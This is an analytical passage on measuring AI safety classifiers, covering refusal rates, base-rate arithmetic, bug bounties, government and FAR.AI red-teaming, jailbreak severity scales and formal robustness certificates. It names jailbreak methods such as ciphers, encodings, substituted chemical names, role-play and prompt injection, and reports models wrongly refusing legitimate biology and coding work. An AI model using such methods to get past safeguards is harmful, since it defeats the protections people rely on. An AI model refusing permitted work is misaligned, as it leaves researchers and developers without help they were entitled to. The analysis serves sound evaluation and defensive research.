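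A figure for robustness therefore means little without the refusal rate at the same threshold. When Sharma and colleagues re-ran a sample of the red teamers' prompts on the prototype Anthropic tested in its first bounty, only about 0.5% of the attacks succeeded, but the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version with the same constitution let even fewer of those attacks succeed and had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. Better training can evidently reduce both errors at once, although the comparison favors the new version because the red teamers wrote their prompts to defeat the old one.

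### What the published rates count

Anthropic has published refusal rates for several generations of constitutional classifiers. The first three rows come from Sharma and colleagues and the last four from Cunningham and colleagues.

| System | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved version, same constitution | About 1.74% | False positives on Claude.ai traffic |
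| Improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points | Rise in refusals over the unguarded model in 5,000 conversations |
| "Last generation" in the 2026 paper | 0.073% | Share of production queries refused |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | Share of production queries refused |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | Share of production queries refused |
| Final 2026 system | 0.050% | Share of queries flagged in a month of traffic |

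Anthropic notes that the rise of 0.38 percentage points was not statistically significant. If the unguarded model refused 1% of conversations, a comparison of two samples of 5,000 would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The lack of significance doesn't justify treating the rise as zero, however, because adding a classifier should only add refusals. The rise amounts to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. If the classifiers caused all 19, a 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from about 0.23 to 0.59 points.

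When Anthropic announced the final system, it compared 0.05% with 0.38% and reported a drop of 87%. The two numbers aren't directly comparable. The earlier system looked only for chemical weapons, while the later one also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two teams also set their thresholds differently. Sharma and colleagues allowed up to 0.5 points of extra false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations and up to 5% on single questions, whereas Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat.

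The studies also use different units. Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations and compared refusals with and without the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries that the final system flagged in a shadow deployment, in which a system runs on real traffic but its verdicts don't affect users. If each of 20 queries in a conversation has an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1%.

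The 2026 paper's own figures give a fairer comparison. Its version of the last-generation design refused 0.073% of queries, and the final system refused 0.050%, about a third less. The final system refused more than the exchange classifier and the cascade that preceded it, but red teamers found fewer serious vulnerabilities in it per attempt. Even these four rates aren't perfectly comparable, because the systems guarded different versions of Claude and may have received different traffic.

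### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose that people hold a million conversations with a chatbot, ten of them harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones. If π is the share of conversations that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* its false positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

The classifier catches 9.5 harmful conversations on average. The table shows how many harmless conversations it blocks at each of four false positive rates. These rates are published figures, used here as if they were all measured per conversation.

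| False positive rate | Harmless conversations blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | About 500 | 2% |
| 0.38% | About 3,800 | 0.25% |
| 1.74% | About 17,400 | 0.05% |
| 44% | About 440,000 | 0.002% |

For half of the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. The result depends heavily on how many conversations are harmful. If 1,000 were harmful instead of the assumed ten, about two-thirds of the blocks would be correct at the lowest false positive rate in the table.

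A classifier can be worth using even if 98% of the conversations it blocks are harmless. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, it blocks about 53 harmless conversations for each harmful one, which may be acceptable if the harmful one is about a nerve agent. A stricter threshold is harder to justify. If raising the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.38% increased detection from 95% to 98%, the system would block 3,300 more harmless conversations to stop 0.3 more harmful ones, or about 11,000 for each additional harmful one.

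The same arithmetic makes a single block very weak evidence against a user. A company that closed accounts after one block would mostly close innocent people's accounts.

### Who gets refused

Some people get refused far more often than the average over all traffic indicates. Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons classifiers on 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat. Claude refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the rise in refusals they caused in general traffic.

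The classifiers wrongly flagged harder questions more often. Sharma and colleagues report a false positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% on graduate-level ones from GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the researchers attribute the mistakes mainly to the classifiers' limited grasp of chemistry. If they are right, false positives should become less common as models improve.

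The problem became much more visible in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers covered most of biology and chemistry, as well as cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Many refusals of harmless requests were therefore correct under the classifier's policy, but they still left the people who asked worse off.

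*Claude Fable 5* (2026), a results page from the AI benchmarking firm Vals AI, describes a high rate of refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions. The firm therefore let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused. With this help, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the score was 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

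The 37.6-point gap comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the test. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score by only 0.2 points. Exam questions don't represent what users typically ask, but a chemistry student's questions may well be closer to GPQA than to average traffic.

Professional biologists still faced frequent refusals in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. LatchBio, a biology software company, ran the model 10,552 times on its benchmarks. On one benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. The model refused nearly everything about pathogens, but also refused to interpret genetic variants that affect how people respond to drugs. It never refused tasks about zebrafish, mice and other model organisms.

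LatchBio also found that refusals depended on the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and runs its commands. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time with one harness and 16.8% with another. The biology was the same in both cases, so this is a failure of invariance on legitimate work. A refusal can also waste work already done. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after it had run four commands.

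### Fallback models

Anthropic's first remedy is to fall back to a weaker model, so users get a less capable answer instead of a refusal. Customers who build on Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to enable this fallback, or their users will still get a refusal.

Sending flagged harmless requests to a weaker model avoids refusing them but can still lower performance. In July 2026, Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity classifier and acknowledged that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on a software engineering benchmark fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, even though Opus 4.8 answered the blocked prompts. Almost all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score barely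 changed on a separate benchmark of professional work.

The loss can be greater when fallback models help with most tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that they helped with 195 of 262 tasks on SRE Bench. Fable 5.1 scored 22.90% with their help and 10.69% when those tasks counted as failures.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

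### Better examples near the boundary

Developers can also train the classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests more precisely. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues looked for harmless topics that a classifier refused too often, added them to the harmless half of the constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced false positives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest generating more examples close to the intended boundary and using training data that looks more like real traffic. Sharma and colleagues found that examples near the boundary can make the training data noisier if they aren't labeled carefully.

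Anthropic used this approach for Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. After it rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally respond to harmful and dual-use research. Its announcement doesn't include a detection rate from before or after the change, so readers cannot tell how much of the drop came from a better classifier and how much from a narrower safety margin.

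A policy change can also reduce interventions without making the classifier more accurate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool, and attributes part of the reduction to a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. The classifiers still redirect requests to write code that exploits such vulnerabilities.

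### Trusted access

More training data cannot help a classifier distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone planning an attack if both ask the same question about growing a virus. Trusted access programmes add information missing from the text by checking who is asking.

Anthropic runs separate access programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Through the life sciences programme, approved scientists can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards designed for professional research. Its other safeguards remain in place. This lets Anthropic keep a wide safety margin for the public without applying it to every biologist, but it helps only those who can get approval. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, only a limited set of US organisations had access.

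## What bug bounties and independent red teams have found

Anthropic has run several bounties on its constitutional classifiers, and the UK government and the nonprofit FAR.AI have tested models from several companies. Like the automated tests, nearly all of these exercises target a complete system, so an attack can fail even if no classifier catches it.

### The first bounty

Sharma and colleagues recruited testers for their prototype through the bug bounty company HackerOne. They received 800 applications, invited 405 people and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to get a Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the system worked, and for most of the programme they could submit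 answers, learn which ones had passed and try once more.

The researchers estimated the total effort from usage logs, calibrated against hours that participants reported in surveys. Their mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is therefore cautious, although all these estimates would be too high if participants overstated their hours.

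A language model graded each answer against a list of details that models without safeguards typically gave. An answer passed if it got at least half the average score of answers from those models. Participants submitted 113 reports, of which nine passed on more than six of the ten questions and none passed on all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as a model without safeguards gives, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports.

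Participants found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, which limits how easy one could have been for this group to find. If they had found one every 1,600 hours on average, the chance of finding none would have been about 5%. The limit applies to people with similar skills and incentives. Participants got paid once they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything better.

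Attackers succeeded on the hardest question in four reports and on the easiest in more than 30, so the same attacks might have included a universal jailbreak if all ten questions had been easy. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that an attacker would need answered.

The researchers also use the results to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder someone who needs help with a long process. They assume the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the most successful participant, and gets partial information otherwise. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present this only as an illustration, because it assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. Someone who gets stuck on one step might also find the answer elsewhere.

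### Rewordings that changed the question

When Sharma and colleagues read the highest-scoring reports, they found that participants had mostly exploited the grader. Some had reworded a harmful question until it looked innocent. Others had prompted the model to write very long answers, which scored well because they mentioned so many things.

Suppose the bakery runs a contest to extract its ginger biscuit recipe, and a contestant asks how people generally make spiced biscuits. The assistant's answer mentions flour, butter, treacle and a hot oven. A grader that checks for those words might count this as a successful extraction, even though the assistant revealed only what is in any cookbook. The classifier correctly allowed the question, because the rewording had changed its meaning.

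These reports are therefore poor evidence about invariance. Some rewordings may have kept enough of the original meaning to get harmful help, in which case the classifier did fail. The researchers acknowledge that their grader had trouble distinguishing harmless background knowledge from information that would help an attacker, and could mistake either for the other.

To find out how much each safeguard contributed, the researchers ran a random 10% of the bounty queries against several versions of the system.

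| System | Share of queries that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model trained to answer everything | About 16% |
| Claude with its normal safety training | About 14% |
| Claude with an input classifier | 2% |
| Claude with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The 16% is surprisingly low for a model that will answer anything. Sharma and colleagues think participants had changed many questions so much that even this model's answers no longer counted as harmful. The classifiers cut the rate from 14% to 0.5%, a reduction of about 96%. Because the queries and the main model stayed the same, this comparison isolates their effect much better than the contest does.

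It probably understates how vulnerable Claude is without classifiers. The participants were writing prompts to get past classifiers, and a prompt disguised for that purpose may get a worse answer from the main model. In the automated test of the later chemical-weapons system, 86% of attacks succeeded against Claude alone. The prototype behind the 0.5% figure also had a 44% refusal rate.

### A week open to the public

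In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a newer system that covered only chemical weapons. The demo had eight levels, each with one question, and an automated grader immediately marked whether an answer was detailed enough. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chat interactions.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, which needed substantial changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer to the last one. The other two got answers to all eight questions without using one general strategy throughout. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

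One universal jailbreak in roughly 8,400 hours across the two contests is too little evidence to conclude that this system was weaker than the prototype, which had survived for two months. About 44% of those hours were spent on the demo, so if both systems had been equally hard to break, the jailbreak would still have had about a 44% chance of being found there.

The demo is better evidence about invariance than the bounty. Successful strategies included using ciphers and encodings to get past the output classifier, and replacing chemical names with harmless words. Both preserve the meaning for a reader who knows the code, so a classifier that misses them has failed at the task its data augmentation was meant to prepare it for. Role-play also worked, as did prompt injection, in which a user's text is written to look like an instruction with more authority.

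The grader made few mistakes that mattered. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those on the fourth question, but most people ran it again. Anthropic calculated that fixing the fault would have changed 0.26% of all grading outcomes.

Anthropic points out two advantages participants had over a real attacker. They got instant feedback on their answers, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could update the classifiers and investigate users who repeatedly set them off. However, a real attacker has more than seven days. Since all four successes came at the end, a longer contest might well have produced more.

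### Comparing four generations

Cunningham and colleagues ran bounties on four systems, from their own version of the 2025 design to the final system with a probe. Each bounty had eight questions, and the top prizes ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. Full universal jailbreaks were too rare to use for comparing the systems, so the researchers counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that get answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

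They divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries because some systems were tested much more than others. The last column of this table adds approximate 95% confidence intervals, which their paper does not give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
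| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The intervals assume that discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. If testers should expect λ discoveries in a campaign, the probability of finding *k* is

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

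For the final system, *k* is 1. The upper limit is the value of λ at which the chance of one or fewer discoveries is 2.5%, so e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025. This gives λ ≈ 5.57, which over 198 thousand queries is 0.028 per thousand. A campaign of this size could therefore have found just one vulnerability by luck in a system where it would find five on average.

All four intervals overlap, which does not rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison of the oldest and newest systems is also inconclusive. If the two were equally vulnerable, their 14 vulnerabilities would split at least this favourably for the newest system about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer designs, which all judge the reply together with its prompt, gives somewhat stronger evidence. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system. If the newer designs were as vulnerable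 as the oldest, they would do this well only about 4% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because we chose the grouping after seeing the results.

More testing could show whether the final system's rate differs from the last generation's. If the final system's rate stayed at 0.005, the two intervals would stop overlapping after about 1.6 million queries, eight times as many as it received.

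Real discoveries may also be less independent than the Poisson model assumes. One person who finds a good trick may submit several versions of it, which would make the true intervals wider.

The rules also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues gave testers practice questions with grading criteria, replaced four of the eight questions, and shifted the rewards towards more universal attacks. Better preparation should help testers find more vulnerabilities. However, the researchers also stopped limiting queries with a credit budget, so testers may have sent more queries for each idea. That would lower the number of vulnerabilities per query even if the classifier had not improved.

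The time testers took to find vulnerabilities does not clearly rank the systems either. In the last-generation system, they found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. They found one such jailbreak in the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the final system took 30. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak.

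A footnote about the cascade shows how much the result can depend on who is testing. In the bounty, no jailbreak got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But expert red teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. However many hours its participants work, a bounty that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that a more skilled group would also fail.

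### More recent bounties

A later bounty on one of Anthropic's biology classifiers was smaller. Testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 智东西. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. This is less reassuring than the first bounty because testers spent so few hours. Even if a universal jailbreak had turned up every 143 hours on average, there would have been a 5% chance of finding none. Anthropic's automated, Claude-based system Anvil has since found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity comparisons and matched them in the other.

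OpenAI started a similar series in July 2025. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks, to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered a top prize of $25,000 for a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions from a clean chat without setting off moderation. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000.

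The number of questions fell to five for GPT-5.5, according to Cyber Security News (2026). This makes the challenge easier to complete, unless the questions are also harder. The permanent programme that followed began with GPT-5.6 and has a $50,000 reward.

OpenAI requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and its announcements give rules and prizes but no results. Keeping a working jailbreak secret protects the public while the company fixes it. But when no win is made public, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards held, few people tried, or a winner isn't allowed to talk about it. Similarly, a doubled reward could mean that OpenAI expects jailbreaks to take more work, or that it wants to attract better testers.

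### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests safeguards in partnership with AI companies. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of two years of work. According to the report, AISI staff had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. These attacks reliably extracted forbidden answers, which were about as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

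AISI compared the effort needed to jailbreak two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. For the older system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. The newer one required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI credits such progress to extra layers of protection, including constitutional classifiers, and to companies fixing universal jailbreaks faster.

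Two systems are not enough to establish a trend, and much of the difference comes from whether an attack was already public. Discovery time measures only the first successful attacker's work. If somebody published the seven-hour attack, others might be able to repeat it in minutes until the company fixed it.

The seven hours are far fewer than the 4,720 that testers spent on Anthropic's first bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but both the systems and the testers were different. AISI's testers were specialists, and some of its work draws on inside knowledge. OpenAI reports that from May to August 2025 AISI used information about the design of OpenAI's safeguards to create attacks, and that OpenAI built custom configurations for the tests. The teams spoke about weekly, and AISI retested each system after OpenAI had strengthened it. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but an outsider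 could need much longer. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its expert did.

Progress has also been uneven. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. The same model was often much easier to jailbreak for requests unrelated to biology. Models whose weights anyone can download are especially hard to protect because a user can switch off a separate classifier.

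More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, AISI found that differences in scientific ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI suggests that greater capability can even reduce robustness if the safeguards do not keep up. For example, a user and a strong model might converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not understand.

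### What an attack costs

FAR.AI estimated the effort of an attack in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, including role-play, false claims of authority, translations and encodings. Most were adapted from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 combinations of these blocks at random, and an experienced red teamer chose 500 more. The researchers tried all 1,500 on four companies' leading models in June and July 2026.

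Timm and colleagues tested in three rounds because running every combination on all 360 harmful requests would have been impractical. In each of five domains, such as biology or cybersecurity, a combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 others. They tested the combinations that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in the domain, and they call a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of those.

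| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

When an expert picked the combinations instead of choosing them at random, the share that succeeded rose from 6% to 77% for Grok and from 2% to 46% for Gemini. The expert did not tailor the choices to any particular model, so someone who did might do better.

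The $14,000 figure for Fable 5 comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the project. It is a statistical lower bound calculated from a search that found nothing, not a price at which anyone has offered to break the model. A longer search that also found nothing would have produced a higher figure. The estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

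The zeros are also less certain than they look because the grading missed many real successes. An answer counted as a success only if all three automated graders agreed. When people checked 600 answers, they found that this procedure counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the misses fell evenly on all successful answers, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the graders missed a third of successes, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67%.

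The graders' misses are evidently not spread so evenly, because the same graders found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an older model, Grok 4.3. They may mostly miss borderline answers. But the procedure could easily have missed some jailbreaks that met the 75% standard, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted. The missed successes are unlikely to explain the huge gap between the top and bottom of the table, because the graders missed them at similar rates for the two vulnerable models that people checked most closely.

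FAR.AI's results are consistent with AISI's finding that every system has a universal jailbreak. AISI's experts could study a system's responses and develop a new attack, whereas FAR.AI fixed all its attacks in advance and left out methods that adapt to the target. Timm and colleagues say these adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. They describe their test as a minimum standard. It identifies models that known methods can break, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks that weren't on the list.

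The leaderboard also doesn't show how much of the difference comes from classifiers. Timm and colleagues note that the most robust models have had layered defences for more than a year, but they tested each model through its ordinary interface and never with its classifiers removed. They also did not count refusals of harmless requests. They tested Fable 5 in mid-July, before Anthropic rewrote the classifier that had blocked almost everything in biology, so part of the model's strong result may reflect an unusually wide safety margin.

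### What counts as universal

The same word refers to different achievements in different exercises. Suppose a jailbreak has the same independent chance of getting a good enough answer to each question, and the attacker tries each question once. The table shows how often the jailbreak would meet each standard if that chance were 60% or 85%.

| Standard | Jailbreak that works 60% of the time | Jailbreak that works 85% of the time |
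|---|---|---|
| All ten questions (Anthropic's first bounty, OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty) | 0.6% | 20% |
| All eight questions (Anthropic's public demo) | 2% | 27% |
| All five questions (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty) | 8% | 44% |
| More than five of eight questions (high-risk vulnerability) | 32% | 89% |
| At least 75% of 72 requests (FAR.AI) | Under 1% | About 99% |

A jailbreak that works 85% of the time would usually fail the standard in Anthropic's first bounty but almost always count as universal under FAR.AI's. It would still give an attacker a great deal of help, especially one who could ask again when an answer was poor. FAR.AI's standard also distinguishes the weaker jailbreak from the stronger one most reliably, because it uses many more requests and luck matters a lot when there are only eight or ten.

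Participants in a bounty can repeat a question until they get a good answer, so the stricter standards are easier to meet than the table implies. The standards also differ in what they require of an answer. Anthropic's bounties accept half the detail that an unguarded model would give, whereas AISI looks for accuracy close to that of an unguarded model. FAR.AI checks that an answer is specific and relevant but does not directly test whether it is correct.

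These differences became a public dispute in June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its release, and that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. Quartz (2026) reports that after Fable 5 returned from a suspension that month, Anthropic said the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. Anthropic was working on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

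Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is in cybersecurity. It treats universality as a matter of degree and adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. The total places the jailbreak in one of five bands, from informational to critical, and each band is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

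A jailbreak's rating can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Just before then, the jailbreak would have given an attacker something no other tool could. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the jailbreak adds nothing and falls into the lowest band, even though the classifier has made the same mistake.

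## What a formal guarantee would have to prove

A formal guarantee is a proof that a classifier has an exactly stated property for every input in an exactly defined set. Red teamers can find weaknesses, but however long they search, they cannot show that none exist, as such a proof could.

The bakery's word filter could have all three. The set is every message of up to 1,000 characters, the property is that the filter blocks any message containing "ginger biscuit", and the proof is a few lines of reasoning about the program that does the search. The guarantee is sound but almost worthless, because a customer can still ask about spiced cookies. What the bakery really wants to prove is

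if *H*(*x*), then *f*(*x*) = block, for every message *x* in the set *S*,

where *H*(*x*) means that answering *x* would reveal the recipe. Nobody can prove this until someone defines *H* in mathematical terms. The bakery would also need a second statement, that the classifier allows everything else, because a classifier that blocks every message satisfies the first.

### World model, specification and verifier

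*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for formal safety guarantees for AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or proves a limit on how likely it is to fail, assuming the world model is right.

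Engineers already write specifications for some machines, such as a limit on the probability that a robot collides with something, but specifications for chatbots are much harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about the world, so a formal version would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

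Developers can simplify a classifier's task by having it judge only what a text discloses, not what happens afterwards. The bakery's rule requires a definition of "reveal" that covers a shopping list, a mention of "a dark syrup" and a remark about the blue tin, but it doesn't require a model of what people do with recipes. The published constitution for chemical weapons is more specific than "harm" because it refers to an official list of chemicals, but its rules are still ordinary sentences.

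Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything people want in every context. Rules written in natural language and interpreted by a black-box AI system are at level 2. With such a rule, a verifier has no independent definition of the right verdict to check the classifier against, so the specification is the main part that a formal guarantee lacks.

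A developer can replace a vague property with a proxy that is easier to define. The bakery might forbid any reply that names more than three ingredients with their quantities. A program can check this, and someone might prove that the assistant complies. But a customer could still get the full list by asking for two ingredients at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies which match people's judgements in normal situations may stop matching them once somebody optimises against the proxy, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

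They also rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Standardised tests are at level 2, tests made by filling in templates at random are at level 3, and automated tools that adapt their inputs to the system's responses are at level 4. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can measure how much of the input space it has not yet covered. Most evidence from benchmarks and red teams belongs on the lower levels. To show what such testing can miss, they note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

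Proofs used to require so much expert work that this alone made guarantees impractical for most software. That is changing quickly. In autumn 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson posted a talk announcement, in *Podcast about the Topic*, about OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem in complexity theory. The proof included a version for the proof checker Lean. But Lean can only check a theorem that someone has stated in its formal language, and nobody has found a way to state "this text would help someone build a weapon" in it.

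The specification can be easier to write for a device that someone might misuse than for the text that might help them do it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Forbidden sequences are much easier to define than forbidden conversations, but blocking them protects against only one of the harms a conversation might lead to.

### Certificates against swapped words

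Researchers have proved useful facts about text classifiers by replacing "has the same meaning" with a condition a program can check. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave each word a fixed list of up to eight similar words. They tried to prove that a classifier gives the right answer for a text no matter how many of its words are replaced with words from their lists.

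Suppose a simple classifier adds up the weights of the words in "share your biscuit recipe" and blocks the message if the total is at least 0.50.

| Word | Weight | Allowed replacements | Lowest possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| share | 0.20 | give (0.15), tell (0.10) | 0.10 |
| your | 0 | none | 0 |
| biscuit | 0.20 | cookie (0.15) | 0.15 |
| recipe | 0.50 | instructions (0.35), method (0.30) | 0.30 |

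There are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 versions of the message. The lowest possible total is 0.55, so the classifier blocks all 18, and nobody has to score them one by one. A 100-word message in which each word has one possible replacement has about 10³⁰ versions, but finding the lowest total takes only 100 comparisons.

Jia and colleagues use a method called interval bound propagation because a neural network does more than add up weights. For each number that represents a word, they calculate the lowest and highest values that any allowed replacement could produce. They use these limits to calculate limits for the network's next layer, and so on up to the final score. They certify the text if even the worst score within the final limits gives the right answer. The limits are wider than necessary because they include combinations of extreme values that no real text produces. The method can therefore fail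 to certify a text whose verdict is stable, but every text it does certify keeps its verdict under all allowed replacements.

The researchers tested this on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. A typical review had about 10³¹ versions. The table shows results for one kind of network on 1,000 reviews. A program searched for versions that the network got wrong, so the true share of reviews with no such version lies between the two columns.

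| Training method | Correct on every version the search tried | Certified correct on all versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Training to improve the certified limits | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Data augmentation helped, but the search still found a misclassified version of nearly two-thirds of the reviews. The networks were very small by current standards, and the main experiment added only four altered copies of each training example. Adding up to 64 copies still did not make the networks highly robust. Constitutional classifiers are much larger and train on more varied transformations, so these percentages don't carry over to them. But augmentation fell short because a training set can contain only a tiny fraction of 10³¹ versions, and that limit applies to constitutional classifiers too.

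Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%, but it made checking much faster. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, whereas searching for misclassified versions of them took more than three hours.

Jia and colleagues also considered a simpler way to get a guarantee, by having the classifier treat every word and its neighbours as the same word. Neighbours of neighbours then have to count as the same too, as in the chain of near-paraphrases in the bakery's seven questions. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 ended up in a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

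*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) describes the broader goal that a classifier's prediction should not change when the input is altered in any way that keeps its meaning. It verifies only that the prediction stays the same when characters are substituted or words are replaced with synonyms.

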